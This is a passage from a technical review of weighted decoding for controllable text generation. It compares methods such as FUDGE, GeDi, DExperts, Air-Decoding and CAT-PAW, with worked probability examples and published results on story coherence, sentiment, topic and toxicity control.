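The repetition discriminator alone did at least as well as all four together, and it improved relevance more than the relevance discriminator did. The relevance discriminator made repetition slightly worse, much as See and colleagues' chatbot began to repeat the user's words when they rewarded relatedness. The contradiction discriminator, which matters most for a plot, had almost no effect. Holtzman and colleagues suspected that its training sentences were too unlike the reviews, and that a score that changes only at the end of a sentence guides the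 search too little.

The study did not vary the weights by hand, so its only evidence on low steering strength comes from the unsteered network. One of that network's reviews included three statements that the reviewer would stay at the hotel again. The steered review was less obviously repetitive, but it was mostly disconnected sentences and switched from "we" to "I" halfway through.

For the novels, crowdworkers preferred the steered text to the original author's continuation by 53% to 29%. This result reflects the limits of the test more than the quality of the system. The real continuations contained surprises and references to earlier parts of the book, Holtzman and colleagues found it hard to get workers to read closely, and five sentences are too few for judging a plot.

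### Plug-and-Blend: scheduling the topics

Lin and Riedl (2021), in *Plug-and-Blend*, let the user decide which topic belongs in which part of the story. The user might ask for ten sentences, with sports in the first five and science in the rest. A planner gives each topic a bell-shaped curve that peaks in the middle of its range, so that one topic fades out as the next comes in. The system then combines the topics:

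P′(word) ∝ P(word | text so far) · Π P(topic | text so far + word)^ω(topic)

The topic probabilities come from a *GeDi* classifier trained on news in four categories: business, science, sports and world. The exponents for all topics add up to a fixed total, so the planner changes the mix of topics from sentence to sentence but not the overall strength of the steering. That strength stays the same even when the story should move to another subject.

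Lin and Riedl took a version of GPT-2 trained on short everyday stories and varied the total control strength from zero to four times *GeDi*'s usual setting. Perplexity rose slowly up to twice the usual setting and faster beyond it. To measure control, they generated the same line with five different mixtures of two topics and used a separate classifier to check whether the results came out in the right order. The order was right more often at higher strengths. They suggested trying increasing strengths and keeping the best sentence by some measure suited to the task, and did not recommend a single value.

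Perplexity does not measure whether a sentence follows the plot, as the paper's own example shows. The prompt is about people protesting against a court ruling, and the strength is twice the usual setting. With sports alone, the next sentence is about a coach in a wheelchair on the way to hospital. With business alone, a bankruptcy judge talks about a bank's unpaid loans. Both sentences are readable and on the requested topic, but neither has much to do with the protest. An equal mixture gives a sentence about "players", which the classifier rates as 84% sports, so giving each topic half the strength does not make the sentence half about each.

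In a test with 45 readers, Lin and Riedl paired a story that changed topic with one that kept to a single topic, and readers correctly picked the one that changed in 75.1% of 201 answers. That is well above what guessing would give, although 51% of the readers also found a transition when both stories kept to a single topic. Lin and Riedl did not ask which story was better, because they only wanted to know whether the control was noticeable.

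Two of their sample stories start with a basketball player and move from sports to science. In one, the ranges for the two topics overlap by a sentence, and the player's wife has been working on "the project", which hasn't appeared before. She later gets a computer. In the other, the ranges are adjacent but don't overlap. The narration switches to the first person, and the story ends as a complaint about running Super Mario 64 on a laptop. The topic changed as scheduled in both stories, but the schedule contains topics but no events, so the model has no guidance on what should happen to the player.

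### DOC: a controller that follows an outline

*DOC* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2022) puts the events into the plan. It first expands a short premise into a three-level outline, in which each item has two to five sub-items. The lowest level contains single events, such as a character overhearing a conversation. OPT-175B, Meta's open model with 175 billion parameters, then writes a passage for each event. Its prompt contains the characters, a summary of the story so far, the current event and the next one. The stories average about 3,500 words, several times more than the model could process at once in this set-up.

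A much smaller model, the controller, estimates whether the passage so far matches the description of the current event. It works like FUDGE, Yang and Klein's earlier method, and adds its weighted scores to the logits of OPT's 100 most probable tokens. The first version let passages drift off topic after a good start, because each passage in its training data either matched its description throughout or not at all. Yang and colleagues therefore cut passages at a sentence boundary and attached the ending of another passage from the same story. Training on these examples taught the controller to detect where a fluent text goes off topic.

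The strength starts at 0 for each event, so the prompt alone guides the first 64 tokens. If the event is not finished, the strength rises to 3 for the next 64 tokens, then to 6 and 9, and stays at 10 after that. At 10, even a modest gap between the controller's estimates for two words, such as 0.6 against 0.5, multiplies the odds of the first word relative to the second by about six. Two other models score each passage for relevance and coherence. The system moves to the next event once the scores are good enough and stop improving, so an event that follows easily from the prompt never reaches a high strength.

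Yang and colleagues compared DOC with Re³, an earlier system by the same four researchers that had only a three-point outline and no controller. Both systems used the same writer model, characters and main outline. Annotators judged passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from 20 stories. They found 67.6% of DOC's passages coherent, compared with 45.1% for Re³; 65.3% faithful to the outline, compared with 37.1%; and 60.1% interesting, compared with 39.4%.

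A smaller test, on ten stories, removed one component at a time. In each cell, the first figure is for the reduced system and the second for the full one:

| Removed component | Coherent | Faithful to main outline | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed outline | 61.8% / 73.5% | 41.2% / 64.7% | 57.8% / 66.7% |
| Controller | 62.7% / 70.6% | 52.0% / 73.5% | 58.8% / 50.0% |

Only the differences in faithfulness are statistically reliable, and the detailed outline and the controller contributed about equally to them. However, the version without the detailed outline also used a fixed strength and fixed passage lengths, so some of the outline's apparent benefit may come from the changing strength. For interest, the two components' figures point in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues credited the outline with most of DOC's advantage in interest and suspected that the controller made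 the stories slightly less interesting.

The controller made the clearest difference to small events, raising the share that appeared in or near the right passage from 37.8% to 58.5%. The prompt alone therefore achieved nearly two thirds of what the full system did, and about four in ten events were still missing with the controller. Some of those events were too vague or did not fit the story, which no weight can fix. A higher weight might have brought in others, but Yang and colleagues saw that it also made the text narrow and repetitive.

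Other errors were unrelated to the strength of control. Characters changed name or gender, which the controller couldn't catch because it checks each passage only against its event, not against facts from earlier pages. A mistake in the outline also spread to every passage that relied on it. When 20 people edited outlines and read the resulting stories, 80% said DOC gave them more control and 5% chose Re³. However, one participant said DOC's dialogue got stuck in a loop about who was faster, and enjoyed Re³'s storytelling more.

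### What story systems use now

Story systems now rely mainly on planning and prompting. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) lists three dominant ways to keep long texts coherent, which are planning before writing, dividing the work among several model agents, and reviewing the text afterwards. None of these requires changing word probabilities.

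Practical reasons probably contributed to this. DOC needed the logits at every token, and the commercial interface to GPT-3 would have had to process the whole prompt again for each token. Even with an open model, DOC took two to three times as long as Re³. Writing the plan into the prompt works with any model and needs no weight.

A recent system by Wan and Chen fixes an outline and then writes chapter by chapter. After each chapter, the model updates a record of where the characters are and what they know, what has happened, and what the story has set up but not yet resolved. The next prompt contains the outline and this record. The model can also search earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them. The record addresses DOC's problem with forgotten facts and keeps details that the model invents while writing, which an outline written in advance cannot include.

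Wan and Chen compared five methods on stories of about 10,000 words. A language model counted the contradictions per 10,000 words, for which lower is better, and quality was scored separately, with higher values better:

| Method | Contradictions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Quality | Contradictions, GPT-5.6 Luna | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Retrieved facts (DOME) | 16.8 | 4.9 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
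| Event plan and compressed history (StoryWriter) | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Outline and rolling summary | 9.2 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Outline and tracked record | 6.4 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 9.3 |

Planning does not always help, since DOME did much worse than direct writing with both models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a plain summary worked as well as the more elaborate tracked record. Direct writing produced good prose but often missed the requested length. Only 21% of DeepSeek's first attempts came within 20% of it. The tracked record is more useful for long books, and Wan and Chen found no noticeable decline in consistency or quality up to 100,000 words.

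This comparison includes no decoding-time steering. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered stories through the model's activations, but they did not compare the results with a prompted version. The preference for planning is therefore based on what developers build and on older tests such as DOC's, not on a direct comparison of current methods.

Jung and colleagues tried to change how many of a story's events alter the relations between characters. They measured steering strength in units scaled to each model's activations and tested values from 1 to 32. With OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, strengths of 1 and 2 had no clear effect. A strength of 16 raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and reversing the direction lowered it by 24. The changes were larger at 32, but when steering upward, 8 of 100 stories had disruptive repetition and 7 contained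 no events. Gemma-4-31B, a model of similar size, never showed the intended control. Most of its stories had broken down at 8, and all of them had at 16. Where the method worked, it changed the proportion of a kind of event but could not specify which event should happen.

Decoding-time control is still useful for removing stock phrases from generated prose. *Antislop* (2025) describes a sampler that checks for complete unwanted phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper". When one appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s) and draws again. The user sets s between 0 and 1, and 0.5 corresponds to a weight of about −11.5. Because the penalty applies only after the whole phrase appears, the model can still use "voice" elsewhere. If the model picks the same token again despite the penalty, the sampler keeps the phrase.

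## Trained classifiers and expert models as the steering signal

The story systems DOC and Plug-and-Blend build on more general methods, FUDGE and GeDi respectively. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. GeDi compares the predictions of two versions of a small language model. DExperts takes the difference between the logits of two small language models and adds it to the main model's logits. All three methods fit the general weighted-decoding formula, but the same weight has a different effect in each.

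To illustrate all of them, suppose a model has written "The food is" and the user wants a positive restaurant review. The example allows only three next words to keep the arithmetic short, with invented probabilities of 50% for "served", 30% for "cold" and 20% for "delicious".

### FUDGE: predicting the finished text

An ordinary sentiment classifier is trained on complete reviews, not on fragments such as "The food is served". Yang and Klein therefore trained a classifier on the opening fragments of each text, ending at every word, and gave each fragment the label of the whole text. This classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. The estimate, raised to the power λ, replaces the ordinary classifier's output in the usual formula.

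Say the classifier's estimates are 0.5 with "served", 0.2 with "cold" and 0.9 with "delicious". At λ = 1, "delicious" rises from 20% to 37%, "cold" drops to 12% and "served" stays at about half. At λ = 5, "delicious" rises to 88%.

FUDGE's classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, so FUDGE can favour a word that lacks the attribute itself but helps a later word achieve it. In one test, FUDGE had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line rhyming with "fear". It wrote "pretty" before "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

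Yang and Klein left λ at 1, the Bayes' rule setting, for verse and translation. For verse, they combined classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of a sentence. FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task and none for PPLM. Perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9. When translating Spanish conversations into formal English, FUDGE kept the meaning, with no loss of overlap with reference translations, but changed the style only slightly, raising an automatic formality score from 0.41 to 0.48. A separate model that rewrote the translations in a formal style reached 0.97 but lost more than half of that overlap.

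For topics, the classifier estimates the probability that each listed word will appear later in the text, and FUDGE adds λ times the average log-probability, with λ = 4. Annotators judged 74% to 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, depending on which other method's text they saw alongside, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE's fluency scores, between 4.16 and 4.30 out of 5, were no worse than the unsteered model's 4.11.

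Raising FUDGE's λ from 2 to 8 increased the number of related words per text from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity from 38.6 to 56.5, while Dist-1 stayed near 0.35. A weight of 8 had reduced the fantasy texts to repetition under plain word-list weighting, but the two weights are not equivalent because FUDGE divides its weight across the whole list. With 100 listed words, each word's log-probability gets a weight of only 0.08. Yang and Klein tried no value above 8, so their results do not show how high λ can go before FUDGE's output degrades severely.

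### GeDi: comparing two versions of a model

FUDGE runs its classifier on every candidate word, so to save time it considers only the language model's top 200. GeDi scores the whole vocabulary at once. Its guide is a small language model trained on texts with a label at the start, such as "positive" or "negative". GeDi runs the guide once with each label and applies Bayes' rule:

P(positive | text + word) = P₊(text + word) / (P₊(text + word) + P₋(text + word))

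Suppose the positive version gives "served" 30%, "cold" 16% and "delicious" 54%, and the negative version gives them 30%, 64% and 6%. If the earlier words are equally likely under both labels, the estimates are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the same as FUDGE's. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on adapting language models, describes a trade-off in which a classifier can concentrate on the attribute, while a class-conditional model must also learn to predict words.

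The comparison cancels whatever the two versions share. A guide trained on film reviews favours words like "cinematic" under both labels, so those words get little or no bonus. The *GeDi* team generated positive text directly from such a guide, starting from the openings of book chapters, and annotators said 61% of the results resembled film reviews. When the same guide steered GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, only 2% did.

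The team used a weight of 30 for nearly everything, a value they found partly by "eyeballing generation quality". GeDi divides each version's log-probability by the length of the text before applying Bayes' rule, which reduces the influence of any single word. Without this division, a weight of 30 would multiply the odds of "delicious" against "served" by about 45 million. With it, and taking GeDi's learned scale factor to be 1, the estimate for "delicious" at the twentieth token of an otherwise neutral text would be 0.53 instead of 0.9, and the same weight would multiply its odds by about five. The weight therefore has a much stronger effect near the start of a text than later on.

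On a five-point scale, annotators rated the tone of the book passages 3.18 without steering, 3.65 with GeDi's positive steering and 1.98 with its negative steering. The passages still read like books, scoring 4.19 and 4.02 against 4.18 for the unsteered model. For business news, topic relevance rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5, but language quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21 out of 4. GeDi also filtered out words with low attribute scores and penalised repetition, so the weight alone did not produce these results.

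### DExperts: adding the difference

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, drop the classification step. They fine-tune one model on text with the attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. They then add the difference in logits to those of the main model:

new logit(word) = z(word) + α · (z₊(word) − z₋(word))

This multiplies each word's probability by (P₊/P₋)^α before rescaling. With the same two guides as in the GeDi example, the factors at α = 1 are 1 for "served", 0.25 for "cold" and 9 for "delicious". The methods then diverge:

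| Next word | Unsteered | FUDGE or GeDi*, weight 1 | FUDGE or GeDi*, weight 2 | DExperts, weight 1 | DExperts, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| served | 50% | 51% | 42% | 21% | 3% |
| cold | 30% | 12% | 4% | 3% | 0.1% |
| delicious | 20% | 37% | 54% | 76% | 97% |

*Without GeDi's adjustment for length.

FUDGE and GeDi score each word with a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so at a weight of 1 they can at most double a word's odds against a neutral word that scores 0.5. They steer mainly by suppressing unsuitable words. DExperts, by contrast, can boost a strongly positive word without limit. As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues restrict the candidates to the main model's top-p set before adding the experts' scores.

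They used α = 2.0 against toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment, where raising it further cost more fluency for each gain in control. Automatic classifiers produced these results with GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Prompts with a toxic text in 25 tries | Perplexity, toxicity test | Positive text after neutral prompts | Positive text after negative prompts | Perplexity, positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
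| Unsteered | 52% | 25.5 | 50% | 0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52% | 32.6 | 53% | 9% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 22% | 60.0 | 86% | 27% | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 13% | 32.4 | 94% | 36% | 45.8 |

The sentiment columns show why the weight is hard to tune. A weight of 3.2 made nearly every continuation positive after a neutral prompt, but only about a third after a negative one. A larger weight might make more continuations positive after negative prompts while further reducing fluency after neutral prompts, which do not need the increase.

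Both the expert and the anti-expert are needed to make continuations positive while keeping them on topic. With only a negative anti-expert and a weight of 2.0, 4% of continuations after negative prompts were positive. With only the expert, 44% were positive, more than with the full system, but the expert tended to make every text about films.

Strong steering can also discard content. When Liu and colleagues used DExperts to rewrite sentences, a complaint about a restaurant with great food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant" at a weight of 2.0. The output is fluent and positive, but it no longer mentions the rude staff.

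### Attribute collapse and Air-Decoding

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the name "attribute collapse" to the rapid loss of fluency that occurs once the weight passes a critical value. See and colleagues had already encountered the problem with rare words, but Zhong and colleagues looked for its cause in classifier-style guides. In two of their examples, DExperts continues "The book" negatively by repeating variations on "waste of time", and GeDi's positive continuation of "Once upon a time" keeps returning to "Graceland blues".

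Their diagnosis is an imbalance in the steering distribution. Attribute words such as "good" score far higher than ordinary words such as "of", which a sentence needs whatever its sentiment. They illustrate this with the prompt "The painting":

| | "good" | "of" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the positive guide | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Probability under the negative guide | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribute score by Bayes' rule | 0.91 | 0.38 |
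| Attribute score after reconstruction | 0.67 | 0.46 |

At a weight of 1, the Bayes scores multiply the odds of "good" against "of" by 2.4, and the main model's probabilities can still keep the text grammatical. Raising the weight to 10 increases the factor to about 7,000, and the text may well read "The painting good".

Air-Decoding compresses the guides' probabilities before comparing them. It replaces each probability p with

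p̃ = −1 / ln p

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new values. The order of the words within each guide's distribution stays the same, but the gaps shrink. In the example, the factor at a weight of 10 falls from 7,000 to about 40.

Some of this is equivalent to using a smaller weight. For "good" and "of", the reconstruction has the same effect as multiplying the weight by 0.42. But it also treats rare words differently from common ones. If a word is ten times more likely under the positive guide, Bayes' rule scores it 0.91, however rare it is. After reconstruction, it scores 0.67 if its probability rises from 1% to 10%, but only 0.55 if it rises from 0.0001% to 0.001%. The collapsed samples are full of words that are normally very unlikely in their context, so this difference probably explains part of the improvement. Zhong and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

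The guide for each attribute was a prefix of 20 learned vectors placed before the text, which was trained on 5,000 examples while GPT-2 stayed fixed. In the sentiment test, accuracy was high at high weights both with and without reconstruction. Reconstruction kept perplexity within a narrow range as the weight increased, whereas perplexity kept climbing without it. Diversity still declined a little, with Dist-2 falling from 0.61 at a weight of 10 to 0.55 at 140.

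They also compared the 200 most probable words after steering with the top 200 from the main model and the top 200 from the steering distribution. At high weights with reconstruction, about 10% of the steered words were in both of the other lists. Without reconstruction, only about 1% were, so the system had almost no words to choose from that suited both the sentence and the attribute.

With fewer than 500 training examples per guide, perplexity rose with the weight despite the reconstruction. In the topic test, the reconstruction had less to repair because the collapse was milder even without it.

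At the chosen weights, Air-Decoding did better than its rivals on sentiment. Human judges scored fluency and fit with the prompt out of 5:

| Method | Weight | Requested sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency | Fit with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 160 | 94.2% | 169.9 | 2.60 | 3.47 |
| DExperts | 2.4 | 94.7% | 52.0 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| Air-Decoding | 140 | 96.8% | 26.7 | 3.96 | 3.85 |

The comparison puts GeDi at a disadvantage, since its developers recommended a weight of 30. Liu and colleagues ran it with the recommended settings and measured perplexities of 58 and 84 for the two directions of sentiment. Their main model and prompts were different, but the gap between the two sets of results suggests that Zhong and colleagues tested GeDi at a weight well past the point where its text deteriorates.

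### What a trained guide can recognise

After "The food is not", a list of positive words still boosts "good", which makes a complaint more likely. A classifier trained on enough reviews can learn that "not good" is negative. Some attributes have no usable word list. Liu and colleagues give the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which a model trained on toxic comments favours "her" over "his", though no sensible list of offensive words would contain "her". Formality and metre also depend on how words combine.

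DExperts reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level using guide models trained on only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text.

A classifier can recognise an attribute in context without checking whether the reply makes sense. In *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023) controlled the emotion, gender style and question-asking of a Chinese chatbot. Their classifier-based method raised the share of replies with the requested emotion from 55% to 88%, but its replies scored 3.28 out of 4 for sensibleness (fluency and fit with the conversation), compared with 3.46 for the uncontrolled chatbot. Conditional training reached 82% on emotion and kept the sensibleness score at 3.46. The difference is tentative because the evaluation used two raters and 100 conversations, but it agrees with See and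 colleagues' finding that conditional training is safer.

### Why a weight does not carry over

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the texts it scores at 0.8, about 80% have the attribute. Calibration matters for weighted decoding because the method uses the size of the scores, whereas ranking texts requires only their order.

Two classifiers can rank all texts identically and still steer differently in ways that no single change of weight can correct. This happens, for example, if the second is overconfident and its logits are twice as large. When the first gives two candidate words 0.6 and 0.4, the second gives them 0.69 and 0.31. At a weight of 5, the first multiplies the odds between the words by 7.6 and the second by 58. Halving the second classifier's weight would make these factors equal, but it would not work in other cases. When the first gives 0.9 and 0.8, the second gives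 0.99 and 0.94, and at a weight of 5 the factors are 1.8 for the first and 1.3 for the second. The overconfident classifier therefore steers more strongly than the first while the attribute is in doubt, and more weakly once the text seems to have it.

Image generators show the second half of this pattern. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that classifiers often make nearly certain predictions about partly formed images, so the guidance fades early and has little effect on the remaining steps.

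Partial texts cause a related problem. GeDi's toxicity guide could not confidently classify a sentence as harmless until it ended, which is probably why the system sometimes stopped mid-sentence. The team added a fixed bias towards "non-toxic", but this raised all the scores, so they had to raise the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.97 to keep toxic words out. Training on fragments, as FUDGE does, should reduce such errors. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) also trains on every prefix and averages the error within each text, so that long texts do not dominate.

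Some classifiers learn little even about ordinary candidate words. Director, a method that Zhang, Wu and Zhu used for comparison, adds a classifier to the language model that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. Its training labels only the word that came next and pushes the scores of all the others towards 0.5. For a happy reply that begins "nice to meet you", the alternative first words "glad" and "sad" therefore get the same target. A large weight amplifies any accidental difference between their scores.

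A classifier can also give high scores to inputs that lead to bad text. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied models that write from a short numerical code representing the requested attributes. They searched for codes that satisfied the attached classifiers and imposed no other condition. They found such codes, but in models of up to eight billion parameters, outside classifiers detected the requested attributes in the resulting text at about the rate expected by chance. The text was repetitive or drifted off topic. In the two models they measured, these codes lay three to seven times farther from the training examples than codes that worked. Weighted decoding differs in that the main model's probabilities still count at every step, but a very large weight leaves them little influence.

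Calibration errors do not always do much damage. *C³TG* (2025) describes a system that steers text with 17 classifiers by minimising a combined score. Training the classifiers with 20% of the labels wrong reduced the share of texts that met every requirement by only 2.6 percentage points. Rescaling the classifiers' confidence afterwards cut the calibration error by 64% and recovered most of the loss. These results are encouraging for moderate errors, but the test did not involve raising a weight to its limit.

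The published settings show how little a weight means away from its own system:

| Method and who ran it | Sentiment | Topic | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, Yang and Klein | – | 4 | – |
| DExperts, Liu and colleagues | 3.2 | – | 2.0 |
| DExperts, Zhong and colleagues | 2.4 | – | 0.9 |
| GeDi, its developers | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GeDi, Zhong and colleagues | 160 | 150 | – |
| Air-Decoding, GPT-2 Medium | 140 | 60 | 120 |
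| Air-Decoding, GPT-2 Large | 130 | 70 | 140 |

Even when the method stays the same, the weight used varies with the task, the model and the people running the test. Better training of the steering model can also change its effect. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), which steers with a small statistical model of the main model's output, found that training this small model on ten million samples reduced toxicity more than training it on one million. Raising the strength setting still increases control but reduces fluency.

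Combining classifiers makes the differences in scale harder to manage, because the classifier with the largest spread of scores can dominate the rest. *ECO Decoding* gives this as one reason control often weakens when a chatbot has to show a requested emotion and perform a requested type of speech act at once. Using the same weight for FUDGE, Director and the method of Zhang, Wu and Zhu would not have allowed a fair comparison, so *ECO Decoding* tuned each one separately until its replies were as grammatical as those of the unsteered chatbot, then measured how often the attribute appeared.

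## Changing the weight from word to word

A fixed weight applies the same strength of steering before every word, even where the attribute doesn't fit the sentence. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) blamed this for the repetition and nonsense that appear at high weights. They proposed CAT-PAW, an add-on for existing systems that rescales the weight before each word.

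### Where the potato text goes wrong

In their main example, GPT-2 continues the opening "The potato" while PPLM steers it towards the topic of the military by changing its activations. The weight here is PPLM's step size multiplied by the number of steps per word.

| Weight | What PPLM writes |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | Potatoes are a popular vegetable in many European countries |
| 0.06 | China's government attacks the potato plant in an anti-pest campaign, and the army joins in |
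| 0.09 | The potato was one of the first war weapons, and "it was war war for war" |

The last text starts sensibly, calling the potato a food staple, and reaches the words "one of the world's first". Without steering, GPT-2's ten most likely next words include "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits" but no military word. PPLM moves "war" to first place and brings "nuclear" and "weapons" into the top ten. The model then writes "war weapons", and the next sentence is incoherent.

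With CAT-PAW at the same weight, the top candidates are still agricultural words, and the sentence ends with "major crops". The next sentence reaches "the British", where GPT-2 already ranks "army" and "navy" near the top. CAT-PAW moves "navy" to first place, and the text goes on to describe what British sailors ate in the Napoleonic period, which brings in the military while staying on the subject of potatoes.

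This is one selected example, but it clearly illustrates the diagnosis. The same push toward military words is harmless after "the British" but ruins the text after "the world's first", because a military word fits only after "the British".

### Scaling the push by the model's own probabilities

CAT-PAW multiplies the weight λ by a factor f, which it recalculates at every step:

P′(word) ∝ P(word | text so far) · P(attribute | text so far)^(λ·f)

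f = t / τ, where t = Σ P(listed word | text so far)

The quantity t is the share of probability that the unsteered model gives to a list of keywords, and τ is a threshold that the researchers choose. For PPLM and the military list, τ is 0.01. If military words have 0.1% of the probability, f is 0.1 and the steering is a tenth as strong. If they have 5%, the steering is five times as strong.

For sentiment, the keyword list contains both positive and negative words, so the factor is large wherever the model is likely to produce a word of either kind. After "The fruit tastes", GPT-2 may well give "awful" a high probability, and CAT-PAW steers strongly towards a positive word. After just "The fruit", such words are unlikely, so the steering is weak.

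Gu and colleagues also trained a small network to replace the keyword list. It uses GPT-2's internal output to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how relevant the next word will be to the attribute. They made the training labels automatically by scoring how typical words in customer reviews are of the attribute. The network usually did worse than the list, probably because these labels were noisy.

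### What happened to the trade-off

The sentiment test used GPT-2 medium and two negative openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". For each opening, the researchers generated 50 texts of 50 tokens at a series of weights. They plotted perplexity against a classifier's average probability that the text was positive, and fitted a straight line to the smooth part of the curve. A slope of 136.7 means that perplexity rises by 13.7 points when that probability rises by ten percentage points.

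| Method | Slope, fixed weight | Slope, trained regulator | Slope, keyword regulator | Human rating of positivity, fixed and keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 0.04 and 0.10 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 60.5 | 36.5 | 0.13 and 0.19 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 38.3 | 29.8 | 0.16 and 0.18 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 35.7 | 17.7 | 0.09 and 0.23 |

The slopes fell by more than half with the keyword regulator, but they make the improvement look larger than it was. Averaged over all weights, only PPLM's perplexity dropped substantially, from 40.7 to 28.3, with positivity about the same. For the other three methods, perplexity fell by less than two points, while positivity rose by two or three percentage points.

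Three evaluators rated each method's output at its best weight, on a scale from −1 (conflicts with the requested sentiment) through 0 (unrelated to it) to 1 (success). Even the best result, 0.23 for FUDGE, is much closer to 0 than to 1. On 15 openings that do not resist the attribute, such as "The book", the keyword regulator cut the slopes by 32% to 55%, compared with 54% to 76% on the two hard openings.

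Perplexity and positivity also don't measure whether a cheerful tone suits the situation. With the keyword regulator, FUDGE produced a sentence in which the dog had died "in a beautiful, easy-going way". Gu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has to stay friendly when a user is depressed to explain why the task matters, and a grieving user would probably not find this sentence friendly.

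For topics, they tested PPLM and FUDGE on six word lists and five openings, including "The potato" and "The pizza". In all twelve combinations of method and topic, the texts on average contained more listed words and had lower perplexity. Human evaluators saw only the military texts, where topic relevance rose only slightly, from 41% to 43% for PPLM and from 50% to 52% for FUDGE. The military list is difficult because many of its words also have civilian meanings. A high probability for "company" or "tank" raises the factor even if the sentence is about a business or a fish tank.

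### Pushing only where the model agrees

For topics, CAT-PAW pushes hardest where the model is already inclined to write a topic word, and it may therefore withhold control where the user most needs it. The sea words from the first section show how far this can go. Suppose plain word-list weighting used the rule with λ = 2 and a threshold of 5%:

| Opening | Starting share | Share at fixed weight 2 | Regulated weight | Share after regulation |
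|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The accountant signed the …" | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| "On Saturday we drove to the …" | 5% | 28% | 2 | 28% |
| "The captain steered for the …" | 30% | 76% | 12 | over 99.9% |

The rule keeps an implausible ship out of the accountant's sentence but makes a sea word practically certain in the captain's, which widens the difference between the two. The effect could also compound, since each sea word in the text raises the starting share of the others and with it the next weight. Gu and colleagues found no sign of this, as the variety of their topic texts hardly changed. They also capped the regulated weight for every method except PPLM.

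The topic results suggest that withholding the push at some positions need not reduce control over a whole passage. A 50-token text has many positions, and at least one may suit the topic, as "the British" did. A ten-word chatbot reply may have no such position, and CAT-PAW's tests did not include replies to a user.

The objection does not apply when the aim is to keep words out, because the push against toxic words should be strong when they are probable and is unnecessary when they have almost no probability. In the detoxification test, which used two openings known to provoke abuse, CAT-PAW lowered the perplexity of DExperts at its best weight from 33.8 to 20.8, close to the unsteered model's 19.6. Toxicity stayed about the same, moving from 29% to 31%. With PPLM, CAT-PAW lowered both perplexity and toxicity.

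CAT-PAW also adds numbers to tune, and λ must still be set. The threshold for the keyword regulator ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05 across methods and tasks. For sentiment alone, with the same keywords, it was 0.05 with PPLM, 0.03 with FUDGE and 0.0005 with GeDi. At GeDi's setting, the regulator weakens the push only where opinion words hold less than 0.05% of the probability, so it rarely has an effect. FUDGE needed a different cap for nearly every topic, from 6 to 18. The researchers tried each setting fewer than three times on average, so better values may exist, but a user with a new word list would have to search for them.

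### Following the model's uncertainty

*ECO Decoding* needs no keyword list. It bases the weight on entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible next words. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and high when many words are about equally likely. A large weight is likely to break the sentence when entropy is near zero, but when entropy is high, several words are acceptable. Van de Cruys had used the same idea for verse in 2020.

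At each step, the method takes the model's leading candidates and computes one entropy from the model's probabilities and another from the classifier's scores for the same words. Each entropy H gives an exponent:

α = 1 + 1 / (1 + H)

P′(word) ∝ P(word | text so far)^α(model) · P(attribute | text so far + word)^(λ·α(classifier))

Both exponents lie between 1 and 2. The experiments used greedy search, which always takes the top word, so only the ratio of the exponents matters and the effective weight is λ · α(classifier) / α(model). If the model's entropy is 0.2 and the classifier's is 2, the weight drops to 0.73λ, and if the two values are swapped, it rises to 1.38λ. The weight always stays between λ/2 and 2λ, so this adjustment is much gentler than CAT-PAW's.

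Measurements on DialoGPT, a chat model derived from GPT-2, partly support this reasoning. Average entropy was 3.0 before prepositions and 3.7 before punctuation, compared with 4.8 before nouns and 5.0 before adjectives. But it was 5.1 before auxiliary verbs, which a sentence needs for its grammar, so high uncertainty does not always mean that a position is safe to steer.

The main test used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and added entropy-based weights to FUDGE and two other existing methods, Director and DASC. Director (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) builds its classifier into the language model. DASC (Zhang, Wu and Zhu) places words in a shared space of attributes so that words with similar emotional content get similar scores.

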